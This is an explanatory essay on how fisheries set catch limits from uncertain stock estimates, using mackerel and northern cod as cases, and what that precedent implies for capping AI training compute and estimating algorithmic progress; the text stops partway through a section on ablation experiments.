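# Setting limits from uncertain estimates: fisheries catch limits as a precedent for AI training caps

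## How catch limits are set and what a training cap is

A catch limit is the largest weight of fish that a fishery may take from one stock in a set period, usually a year. A stock is a population of one species in one area, such as Northeast Atlantic mackerel, that scientists assess and managers regulate as a unit. The limit that managers adopt is called the total allowable catch, or TAC. Fisheries across the North Atlantic and in United States waters have such limits, as do some tuna fleets.

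According to Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management*, people thought ocean fish were practically inexhaustible until industrial fleets proved otherwise. The Pacific sardine, for example, collapsed in the 1940s. Early regulations restricted only who could fish, with what gear and for how long, and regulators began limiting the catch itself later. Much of the science behind those limits goes back to 1957, when Beverton and Holt published a model of how fishing pressure changes a fish population.

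Fisheries managers must set an exact catch limit, in tonnes, before the season opens, but nobody can count the fish. Instead, a statistical model estimates the stock from surveys of a small part of the sea and from catch reports, which crews sometimes get wrong or falsify. The estimate is often off by a third or more.

Setting a training cap, a legal limit on the amount of computation a developer may use to train one model, poses a similar problem. Developers can measure computation well enough, but it is hard to tell how capable a model a given amount will produce, because training methods improve every year and nobody observes the rate of improvement directly. Fisheries bodies have set binding limits under comparable uncertainty for decades, and their methods and failures are documented.

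Fisheries set catch limits in a yearly cycle. Survey ships and fishing ports supply data. Scientists fit a model to the data (the stock assessment), other scientists review the work, and an advisory body uses the result to recommend a maximum catch for the coming year (the catch advice). Managers then adopt a total allowable catch (TAC), which may differ from the advice. The fleet's catches that year and the new survey data go into the next assessment.

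### What an assessment estimates

An assessment tracks a stock through four quantities. Spawning-stock biomass (SSB) is the total weight of the mature fish. Recruitment is the number of young fish that enter the stock each year, counted at the youngest age the assessment covers. Fishing mortality (F) is the rate at which fishing removes fish, and natural mortality (M) is the rate at which they die from other causes, mostly predators, disease and old age. Both are instantaneous rates, so an F of 0.191 means that the fleet takes about 17% of the fish in a year, not 19.1%, if nothing else kills any.

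F is the only one of the four that managers can set. *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises governments on North Atlantic fisheries, says that management influences stock size only through fishing and that natural variation in a single year can outweigh that influence. Recruitment varies the most. For Northeast Atlantic mackerel, ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) puts the number of two-year-olds at 1.8 billion in 2002 and 26.6 billion in 2012.

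When a fish stock grows by more than it loses to natural deaths, the difference is its surplus production, and a fishery can catch that amount each year without shrinking the stock. Surplus production is low when the stock is very small, because there are few spawners, and when it is very large, because food and space run short. It peaks at a size in between. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that a fishery can take indefinitely, and FMSY is the fishing mortality that produces it.

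The simplest version of this idea is the logistic model:

surplus production = r × B × (1 − B/K)

Here B is the biomass, r is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded stock, and K is the biomass at which an unfished stock levels off. The surplus peaks when B is half of K. If r = 0.4 and K = 1,000,000 tonnes, the peak is at a stock of 500,000 tonnes, and MSY is 0.4 × 500,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 tonnes a year.

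Now suppose that the assessment puts the stock at 500,000 tonnes, managers set the catch at 100,000, and the true biomass is 350,000.

| True biomass (t) | Surplus production (t a year) | Change in the first year under a catch of 100,000 t |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 64,000 | −36,000 |
| 350,000 | 91,000 | −9,000 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 650,000 | 91,000 | −9,000 |
| 800,000 | 64,000 | −36,000 |

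At 350,000 tonnes the stock grows by 91,000, the fleet takes 100,000, and 341,000 tonnes remain. The managers believe they are taking 20% of the stock, but the actual share is 29%. No survey would detect a loss of 9,000 tonnes, but a smaller stock grows more slowly, so the same catch removes a larger share the next year. After five years the stock is down to about 291,000 tonnes, and in the thirteenth year there are fewer than 100,000 tonnes left to catch.

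A stock of 650,000 tonnes also loses 9,000 in the first year, but its growth rises as it shrinks, and the decline levels off near 500,000 tonnes. So in this model, a constant catch at MSY is safe if the stock is larger than managers think, but eventually destroys the stock if it is smaller. Managers reassess stocks every year partly to stop the decline of an overestimated stock, which works only if the next estimate does not repeat the error.

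Working assessments are more detailed than this. An age-structured model follows each year's brood separately. Of 1,000 three-year-olds, 1,000 × exp(−F − M) live to be four, which is 711 fish if F is 0.191 and M is 0.15. SSB is the total weight of the mature survivors at every age, and the analyst looks for the recruitment and fishing mortality that best reproduce the recorded catches and surveys. A state-space model, the type behind the mackerel advice, also treats the true numbers of fish as hidden quantities that vary randomly from year to year and are observed only through noisy data. Fitting the model estimates both the random variation and the noise, and the stated 95% interval is calculated from those estimates. The interval covers only the kinds of error that the model includes. If the analyst fixes natural mortality in advance at the wrong value, the whole series of estimates can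 shift, and the interval shifts with it. Wilberg, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2015) warn in *Evaluation of Acceptable Biological Catch Harvest Control Rules* that most assessments leave out some important source of uncertainty. They count four kinds: the quality of the data, the choice of model, the stock's status and reference points, and the forecast.

A reference point is a value of SSB or F that triggers a change in management. The most important is Blim, the biomass below which reproduction is thought to be impaired. ICES sets another reference point, MSY Btrigger, above Blim, and its advice starts to reduce fishing when biomass falls below that value. These values are estimates too. ICES treats its MSY reference points as valid for only five to ten years because the sea changes. It does not use an estimate of the biomass that would produce MSY, because that figure depends so heavily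 on assuming the future will resemble the past.

### One year of mackerel

The advice ICES published on 30 September 2025 shows the loop in a single document. The assessment combined catch records with a ship-based egg survey held every three years, a summer survey of the Nordic seas and the recovery of tagged fish. Analysts gave catches from before 2000 very little weight because they suspect considerable underreporting.

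The mackerel stock had just been through a benchmark review, a periodic examination of the data and the model with outside experts. A full benchmark generally takes more than a year from proposal to approval, according to ICES guidelines. This one introduced a new assumption about natural mortality, and the stock estimate rose mostly for that reason. The reference points also rose, so the higher estimate did not mean the stock was safer.

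ICES estimated the spawning-stock biomass (SSB) for 2025 at 2.74 million tonnes, with a 95% interval from 1.98 to 3.78 million. The estimate was below Blim, the level under which the stock's ability to reproduce is at risk, which was 3.07 million tonnes, but the interval extended well above it. ICES still had to give one number, and it advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, down 70% from the year before.

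That catch gave the stock an even chance of being above Blim in 2027. Stopping all fishing would have raised the chance only to 61%. The forecast also depended on assumptions about things nobody had yet observed. ICES had to assume the total catch for 2025 because the year was not over. It also had to assume a level of recruitment to estimate the number of two- and three-year-old fish, which made up more than 40% of the projected spawning weight for 2027.

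The decision then passed to governments. The UK Government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* notes that the coastal states received the advice in London on 16 October 2025. Four of them (the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom) agreed on a TAC of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 71% above the advice. The ICES document lists this figure among its alternative scenarios, as the catch that results from reducing FMSY in proportion to the stock's shortfall below MSY Btrigger. ICES had rejected it as advice because it left a 57% chance that the stock would be below Blim in 2027.

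*Results from the mackerel survey*, a report by Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, puts the biomass index for summer 2026 at 1.80 million tonnes. That was 9% higher than in 2025, when the index was at its lowest since 2007. On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, an increase of 102%. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) attributes the increase to the spawning stock being back above the precautionary limit.

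The advised catch doubled even though one survey rose only 9%, probably in part because the ICES rule makes an extra cut when a stock is below Blim. In 2025 that cut alone reduced the advised catch from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes. When an estimate has an interval of nearly 2 million tonnes and is close to Blim, a modest revision can change the limit a lot.

### Who advises and who decides

ICES begins work when a public authority, such as the European Union, Norway or the United Kingdom, requests advice. Under the process ICES sets out for its expert groups, one of these groups carries out the assessment and normally writes the first draft of the advice. Independent reviewers then check the science, a drafting group reworks the text, and the Advisory Committee approves it. According to ICES's *How we work*, the reviewers have no direct stake in the matter, and observers from the authorities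 concerned may follow every step. Member governments appoint scientists to the Advisory Committee, so it is not fully independent of them, but it does not set the catch. In the EU, the European Commission proposes limits and ministers decide. On 5 November 2026, the Commission used ICES advice to propose 2027 limits for 11 Atlantic, Kattegat and Skagerrak stocks, with the ministers' decision due in December (The Brussels Times, *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*, 2026).

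The United States gives its scientists more power. Eight regional councils draw up the plans for fisheries in federal waters, and each has a scientific and statistical committee that recommends a maximum catch. The council may set a lower limit but not a higher one, so it could not exceed the scientific advice as the four mackerel states did in 2025. The Secretary of Commerce reviews the plans and can reject them. US scientists do not necessarily work from more recent data, though. Wilberg and colleagues report that two to three years commonly pass between collecting the data and putting the resulting measures into effect.

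Tunas cross oceans and national borders, so treaty bodies such as the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas manage them. Member states obtain scientific advice and then negotiate the limits. According to *Harvest Strategies*, by the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for stricter fisheries management, an uncertain assessment can lead to vague advice or a wide range of options, and the negotiators then argue about next year's catch. Pew recommends that members agree in advance on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns an estimate of stock size into a catch limit. Kvamsdal and colleagues compare managers who do this to Odysseus tied to the mast, but add that managers have rewritten such rules during crises.

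### The legal duty of caution

The main international text is the UN Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995), which entered into force in 2001. It covers stocks that straddle national boundaries or migrate over long distances. Most of it concerns the high seas, but its article on precaution also covers those stocks inside national waters.

That article requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate, and bars them from citing a lack of adequate science as a reason to postpone measures. Both requirements matter because an industry facing a limit can always ask for better data first. For new fisheries, which have no history to assess, states must adopt cautious catch or effort limits as soon as possible. Those limits stay in place until the data allow a proper assessment, and later measures should, where appropriate, let the fishery develop gradually.

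Annex II of the Agreement applies the principle through two types of numerical reference point. Limit reference points mark the edge of safe biological limits, and the risk of crossing them must be very low. Target reference points represent managers' goals for the fishery, and a strategy must not exceed them on average. States must decide beforehand what they will do when a stock reaches one of these points. If the information is too poor to estimate them, states must set provisional ones, which may be based on a similar, better-known stock, and monitor the fishery more closely until they can improve the estimates.

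The Annex also treats FMSY as a minimum standard for a limit, so a fishing rate that managers might once have aimed for became one they should not exceed.

American law builds its caution into a chain of limits. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries statute, requires annual catch limits at a level that prevents overfishing. NOAA Fisheries' *50 CFR 600.305* (2018), the federal agency's compilation of the guidelines under the Act, defines three steps:

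- The overfishing limit is the catch that results from applying the maximum allowable fishing mortality to the estimated size of the stock. It contains no allowance for error.
- The acceptable biological catch is the scientific committee's recommendation. It cannot exceed the overfishing limit, and it accounts for scientific uncertainty and for the council's policy on risk.
- The annual catch limit is the council's decision, and it cannot exceed the acceptable biological catch. Going over it sets off corrective measures.

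A council may also set an annual catch target below the limit, because catch reports can be late or false and fleets can be hard to stop in time. The guidelines treat this management uncertainty separately from scientific uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the fish stock.

The guidelines suggest that a council could define its risk policy as a probability of at least 50% that the acceptable biological catch will not cause overfishing. A 50% chance is a weak standard, and the agency expects most councils to do better by setting the acceptable biological catch below the overfishing limit. If a council sets the overfishing limit, the acceptable biological catch and the annual catch limit equal without sufficient justification, the Secretary may presume that the plan fails to prevent overfishing.

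In the logistic example, a catch limit set below the overfishing limit can let the stock grow even when its biomass is overestimated. With an estimated biomass of 500,000 tonnes, the overfishing limit is 100,000. Suppose the committee recommends 85,000 to allow for error, and the council adopts it. If the true biomass is 350,000 tonnes, the estimate was 43% too high, but the stock still adds 91,000 tonnes before catch and ends the year 6,000 tonnes larger. If the estimate is right, the fishery gives up 15,000 tonnes of catch that year.

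### Training caps and effective compute

A training cap is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Training a large AI model takes so many that totals are written using powers of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

The same amount of computation yields a better model each year, because researchers find better architectures, better data and better ways to train. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the computation needed to reach a given performance falls. If the factor is 3, a result that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁵ this year. Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement. It is the training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

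effective compute = FLOP used × (yearly factor)^(years since the base year)

Suppose a legislature wants to limit models to 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, so it caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap works as intended on the day it passes. But if algorithmic progress triples effective compute each year, a developer who trains exactly at the cap reaches 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute after one year. After three years, the developer reaches 2.7 × 10²⁷, which is 27 times the intended limit, without anyone breaking or amending the law.

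Fisheries managers had this problem when they limited only gear and seasons. A boat with a stronger engine and better sonar catches more in the same number of days at sea. The Fish Stocks Agreement therefore calls on states to collect data on engine power, hold capacity and fishing gear, so that scientists can convert a day's fishing by different vessels into a common measure. Effective compute is a similar conversion, which adjusts the FLOP used in training for the efficiency of the algorithms. In this respect, a FLOP cap is closer to a limit on days at sea than a limit on tonnes landed.

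To hold effective compute steady, a regulator would have to lower the cap each year by the rate of algorithmic progress, and nobody knows that rate within narrow bounds. As an illustration, if the regulator assumed a factor of 2 a year and the true factor were 3, the effective compute allowed under the cap would grow by 50% a year.

| Years after the base year | Cap the regulator sets (FLOP) | Effective compute it allows | Cap that would have held the line (FLOP) |
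|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The regulator halves the cap every year, but the permitted effective compute still more than triples in three years.

This is the counterpart of the fishery that overestimates its stock. The two limits come from similar sums:

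catch limit = chosen harvest rate × estimated stock

training cap = ceiling on effective compute ÷ estimated efficiency gain

Regulators multiply by the estimated fish stock to set a catch limit, but divide by estimated algorithmic progress to set a training cap. A catch limit is therefore too high when they overestimate the stock, while a training cap is too high when they underestimate progress. Overestimating progress makes the cap too strict. If a regulator assumed that algorithms improved by a factor of 4 a year when the true factor was 3, then after three years the cap would hold developers to 42% of the effective compute that the legislature meant to allow.

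Policymakers have used computation figures mainly to decide which developers owe duties such as disclosure or outside assessment, a milder use than capping training. Even for this purpose, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends mechanisms for revising the values and, if necessary, replacing the metric. An outdated disclosure threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork or misses some developers, but a cap forbids training runs above the limit. Its regulator would therefore need a fresh estimate of algorithmic progress at every revision, and data good enough to defend that estimate against objections from the companies bound by the cap.

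## Collecting data that the industry does not control

Much of the data in a stock assessment comes from the people whose catches the assessment will limit. Skippers fill in the logbooks, buyers weigh the landings, and fleets choose where to fish, which affects how much they catch per hour. Scientists therefore add data that the industry does not produce, above all from research surveys.

| Source | What it measures | What can distort it |
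|---|---|---|
| Landings reports | Weight of each species that boats bring ashore | Crews and buyers can misstate weight, species or area; fish thrown back at sea are missing |
| Logbooks | Where and how a crew fished, what it kept and what it discarded | The crew writes them |
| Commercial catch rates | Catch per hour or day of fishing | Fleets move to the best grounds and buy better gear |
| Onboard observers | Catch and discards on a sample of trips | Crews may fish differently when someone is watching |
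| Cameras | Hauling and sorting on deck | Crews can block a lens or handle fish out of view |
| Research surveys | Relative abundance across the whole area | Weather, water temperature and budget cuts |

On a typical trawl survey, scientists divide the sea into zones by depth, pick stations at random within each zone, and tow the same net at the same speed for the same time every year. Some tows catch almost nothing. A fishing skipper would never make those tows, but scientists include them because the average over all stations is meant to represent the whole stock, not just the places where fish are plentiful.

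### Misreported catches

Fish that a crew leaves out of its records do not count against its quota. For mackerel, ICES publishes an "unallocated" figure, the difference between the official catches and its own estimate of what the fleets took. This figure was 66,022 tonnes in 2005, or 12% of the total catch, and 4,954 tonnes in 2006, or about 1%.

Underreporting does less harm when the reported share stays constant than when it changes. Analysts estimate the size of a stock partly from the reported catch. If crews always report 80% of their catch, the estimated stock and the catch limit both come out about 20% too low. Because the crews still underreport, they exceed the limit, and the true harvest rate ends up roughly where managers wanted it. But if the reported share falls from 80% to 60%, the recorded catch drops by a quarter while the fleet takes as many fish as before, and analysts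 may conclude that fishing pressure has eased.

Checking catches at sea is expensive. GMRI's *Exploring Electronic Monitoring for New England Groundfish Fishery* (2015) cites a federal estimate of $710 for each day an observer spends aboard. CLF's *Victim Impact Statement* (2017), which an environmental group filed in the prosecution of the New England fleet owner Carlos Rafael, says the government could pay for observers on only 14% of the region's groundfish trips in 2016. On the other trips, regulators relied on the crew's own reports of what they caught, how much and where. Coverage then fell to about 6% to 7% of trips, against a target of 15%, according to EDF's *NOAA Report* (2018).

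### The observer effect

Scientists extrapolate from the observed trips to the rest of the fleet, which works only if crews fish the same way when no observer is aboard. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips and carries observers on 140 of them. Crews discard 100 kg of fish per trip with an observer aboard and 300 kg without one. The scientists multiply 100 kg by 1,000 trips and estimate 100 tonnes of discards, but the true figure is 272 tonnes. Doubling the number of observed trips would leave the estimate at 100 tonnes, because a bigger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

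Analysts look for this observer effect by comparing consecutive trips by the same vessel. They measure how much an observed trip differs from an unobserved trip next to it, and how much two consecutive unobserved trips differ from each other. If the first difference is larger, the observer's presence is a likely reason. In simulations, this method detected smaller effects than the alternatives, but when observers covered more than about 60% of trips, it produced false positives and missed real effects.

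Another method is to predict the catch on unobserved trips from the catch on observed ones. In New England's groundfish fishery, the predictions differed from the official catch figures, which suggests that some catch went unreported. But that inference assumes that the observed trips are representative, which is in doubt.

### Cameras

A camera can run on every trip, so crews have no unwatched trips on which to behave differently. Australia put cameras in three fisheries in July 2015. The Australian system also gives fishers regular feedback on how well their logbooks match the footage (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2026).

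*Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared the first two years of logbooks with cameras on board with the previous six years. Reports of discarded fish and of encounters with protected species rose significantly, particularly in the eastern tuna and billfish fishery, where crews recorded more seabirds, turtles and marine mammals. *Changes in logbook reporting following the implementation of electronic monitoring technologies* (Noriega, Emery and colleagues, 2018) found no change in the reported catch of target species that the boats kept. This pattern makes sense if crews had already been recording the fish that someone would see in port and leaving out what only they saw. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude a real change in the number of animals, although such a change would be unlikely to coincide with the arrival of the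 cameras.

*Electronic monitoring for improved accountability in western Pacific tuna longline fisheries* (2021) compared camera, logbook and observer records from tuna boats based in Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia. The logbooks under-reported even retained species, by up to a factor of three, and omitted many discards entirely.

Strong (2026) reports in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that pelagic vessels, which catch midwater fish such as mackerel and herring, must carry remote electronic monitoring in UK waters from 2027. This should improve the catch records for mackerel, but a camera on deck cannot show how many fish are still in the sea.

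### Catch rates that hide a decline

The cheapest guide to the number of fish in the sea is how quickly boats catch them. Analysts call this catch per unit effort, or CPUE, and relate it to the biomass B by a simple formula:

CPUE = q × B^β

The constant q, called catchability, depends on the fleet and its gear. If β is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, a pattern called hyperstability.

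Hyperstability can arise without anyone cheating. Suppose ten equal fishing grounds each yield 100 fish per tow. If the stock shrinks by 60% and the survivors gather on four of the grounds at the old density, the average catch in a survey of all ten drops from 100 fish per tow to 40. Trawlers that fish only the four good grounds still catch 100 per tow.

Usually the catch rate does fall, but by too little:

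| True stock, % of original | Catch rate if β = 1 | Catch rate if β = 0.7 | Catch rate if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 62 | 71 |
| 25 | 25 | 38 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 32 |

With β at 0.5, a stock that has lost three quarters of its fish appears to have lost half. Managers who meant to allow a catch of 20% of the remaining fish would allow 40%. The overestimate grows as the stock shrinks, so the catch rate becomes less reliable as managers' need for an accurate estimate increases.

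Harley, Myers and Dunn tested the formula in 2001 on 297 series that paired catch rates with research trawl surveys. They found strong evidence of hyperstability for cod, flatfish and the wider group of cod-like fish.

Better equipment has a similar effect by raising q. If q grows by 4% a year and the catch rate stays level for ten years, the stock has fallen by 32%, even with β at 1. Pinhorn's *Catchability in Some of the Major Groundfish Fisheries off the East Coast* reports that catchability off eastern Canada rose with the fleets' technology and did not correlate with the abundance measured by surveys. Analysts adjust catch rates for vessel type, area and season, but they cannot adjust for unrecorded improvements in equipment.

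### Northern cod

The cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. The annual catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, most of it taken by foreign fleets. The stock began to recover after Canada extended its jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and cut the foreign share. Canadian scientists then had to judge how fast the stock was growing.

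The scientists had two indices of stock size. Trawler catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, while the research survey consistently pointed to a smaller stock. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, the scientists responsible for the assessments, wrote in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991) that they had usually chosen a figure midway between the two, with no justification for giving either more weight. Murphy and Shelton reviewed the assessment documents in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (1997) and found such averaging only in 1984, 1986, 1987 and 1989. In 1983 the scientists had calibrated the model with catch rates alone. If one index is about right and the other is far too high, averaging them still gives an estimate that is too high.

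The survey itself then gave a misleading value for 1986, far above any earlier one. The scientists did not believe that the stock had grown that much in a year, but they had reasons to think that the 1984 and 1985 values had been too low. The bottom water in those two years was the coldest since the surveys began, and the survey's catches of some lightly fished flatfish had also dropped, as if the net had been missing fish. The jump in 1986 therefore looked like a return to normal. The scientists accepted the 1986 value in their 1987 assessment, which put the biomass of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990, the estimate of the 1986 biomass was about 60% of what the 1987 assessment had given.

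Two more years of data showed that the 1986 value was an outlier. In early 1989 the scientists lowered their estimate of the catch that corresponded to their reference fishing rate to 125,000 tonnes. This was less than half the previous total allowable catch, but managers set the new one at 235,000 tonnes.

Over the next few years the cod gathered in a small offshore area, where trawlers kept up high catch rates while the stock declined. The survey also misled the scientists again, because the fish born in 1986 and 1987 looked abundant when young but disappeared from the survey at ages five and six. Trawler catch rates finally dropped steeply in 1991. In May 1992 the scientists stopped using the catch rates and relied on the survey alone, and later that year the government closed the fishery.

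Researchers still disagree about how much reliance on catch rates contributed to the collapse. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that it was one of two prime causes of the overfishing, and that β was only 0.4 to 0.5. Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the department that had made the assessments, refitted the data and found no evidence of the curve that such a β implies. They found that the catch rate was roughly proportional to the stock until 1988 and too high after that. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, a later reanalysis, also concludes that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years but that the assumed formula was not a significant factor in the collapse.

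The defence is persuasive about the formula, but the catch rates still failed in the last years before the closure, when a warning would have mattered most. The defence also shows that independent data can be badly wrong, since the largest error of the period came from a survey. A freak survey result stands out after two or three more surveys, as the 1986 value did. An upward drift in catch rates caused by better gear or denser shoals is harder to spot because no single year looks odd.

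Unreported catch may have made things worse. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, inshore fishermen reported that their catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets over 12 years, and their unreported catches may have trebled by the late 1980s and early 1990s. Canada's current model estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 in 1992–94, a rate at which only 8% of fish would survive a year without fishing. The model makes some allowance for incomplete catch records, but if that allowance is too small, it would count some unreported catch as natural deaths.

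The government lifted the moratorium in 2024, after 32 years. By then, scientists had revised the assessment method and lowered the limit reference point, below which Canada places a stock in its critical zone. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the spawning stock at 2.0 times that limit. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) put it at 2.3 times the limit, or 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% interval from 423,000 to 696,000. It gave a 70% probability that the stock was in the healthy zone. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* reports that the quota rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

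The data behind this recovery have weaknesses like those of the 1980s data. Scientists tag cod and estimate fishing mortality from the tags that fishers send back. Catches have risen since the reopening but tag returns have not, so the tags imply less fishing than the catch records and surveys do. As an interim measure, the scientists left out all tag data from 2020 onwards, which made the estimates more stable. Nobody knows why the returns are low, but fishers may be reporting fewer of the tags they find.

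The assessment also warns that the stock's status has improved more than its biomass alone would justify, because the reference points were revised downward. If catches are 64,301 tonnes a year, the scenario closest to the 2026 quota, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

### When surveys stop

Collecting independent data requires ships and funding every year, and a missed season cannot be made up later. The northern cod assessment has no trawl survey for 2004, 2021 or 2022. The 2025 survey was incomplete, with fewer tows than planned and gaps in one of the three divisions. The model's stated interval does not include the extra uncertainty this causes.

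Surveys that cover several countries' waters also depend on politics. ICES suspended all Russian participation in March 2022, and Russia's withdrawal took effect on 9 December 2025. *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* (Howell, Aune and colleagues, 2026) explains that Norwegian and Russian scientists now assess Barents Sea cod, haddock and three other stocks in a bilateral group. They still use the methods and harvest control rules agreed earlier, but their advice is no longer ICES advice. The group considers its model for one of those stocks, beaked redfish, rather uncertain, largely because survey coverage is not coherent and age data are limited. It issued advice for one year instead of the usual two while it revises the model.

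### Declared and independent data on AI training

Under a training cap, a developer's declared FLOP would serve the same purpose as a fishing logbook. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on such declarations and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders can assemble a rough survey from chip counts, power use and capability tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Power use alone does not show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing,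 such as climate simulation, and Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Cloud companies' billing records are more specific, but each company's records cover only its own customers. Meters built into the chips would count FLOP directly, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough.

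Chip counts and power use show how much training a developer could do, but not how much capability it gets from each FLOP. Tests that outsiders design and run come closer, because they measure the finished model. But testers need access to the model, which developers in the UK grant voluntarily. To estimate efficiency from a test score, they also need to know how many FLOP went into training, and that figure usually comes from the developer. Outsiders cannot measure unpublished training methods, abandoned experiments or models that a company keeps to itself. Developers sometimes publish data about these, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with its record of pretraining loss, but such data are self-reported, like the catches in a skipper's logbook, and the company chooses what to release.

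## Estimating effective compute and its error

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than 2 times to 60 times a year. Researchers get them by fitting a curve to the results of many AI models, by comparing models that reached the same test score, or by retraining small models without particular innovations.

### Fitting a scaling law to many models

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is pretraining, and the loss is the model's average prediction error. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A simplified version with a term for algorithmic progress is:

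L = E + k × (C × g^t)^(−γ)

L is the loss, E is the loss that no amount of training removes, C is the training FLOP, and t is the number of years since the base year. The yearly factor of algorithmic progress is g, so effective compute is C × g^t. The analyst fits E, k, γ and g to the loss, compute and date of many models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate uses hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and has separate terms for model size and quantity of data. The interval covers sampling error, which comes from having a limited and noisy set of models.

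The method has trouble separating the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because compute and time rise together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that compute used by notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. The estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore sensitive to γ, the exponent that relates loss to effective compute. Suppose compute grows at that rate and the loss above the floor falls by 12% a year. If γ is 0.06, algorithms improved by a factor of 2.1 a year. If γ is 0.05, the factor is 3.1, and if γ is 0.04, it is 6.0. Only models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date help to separate these cases.

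Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that this problem may have inflated the estimated total gain since 2012 about tenfold. Correcting a tenfold error over 11 years would lower the yearly factor by only about a fifth, from 2.8 to about 2.3.

The formula also has one value of g for every year and every size of model, and it covers pretraining only.

### Comparing models that reached the same score

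An analyst can skip the curve and compare two models that earned the same score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions:

yearly factor = (FLOP of earlier model ÷ FLOP of later model)^(1 ÷ years between them)

If one model needed 10²⁵ FLOP and another matched its benchmark score 18 months later with 2 × 10²⁴, the compute needed fell by a factor of 5^(1/1.5), or about 2.9, per year. Unlike loss, a benchmark score reflects everything the developer did to the model, including training after pretraining.

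The main source of error is the FLOP figures, which outsiders often have to guess, and a shorter gap between the models magnifies the error. If the analyst overestimates the earlier model's compute by a factor of two, the yearly factor comes out 41% too high over a two-year gap and at four times its true value over a six-month gap. The later model may also score higher because it was trained on the earlier model's answers or on material resembling the test, or because it computes for longer on each question. The formula counts these gains as algorithmic progress.

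Comparisons of this kind mostly measure catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the well-known example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Catch-up may be much faster than the leader's own progress because followers can copy the leader, who has no one ahead to copy. A regulator who wants to stop others from reproducing an existing model therefore needs the catch-up rate.

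### Removing innovations one at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with a modern recipe, take out one component, and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They express the result as a compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C ÷ C′

Here C′ is the compute the newer method needs to match what the older one achieves with C. The researchers run both versions themselves, so they know the FLOP exactly and can hold everything else constant.

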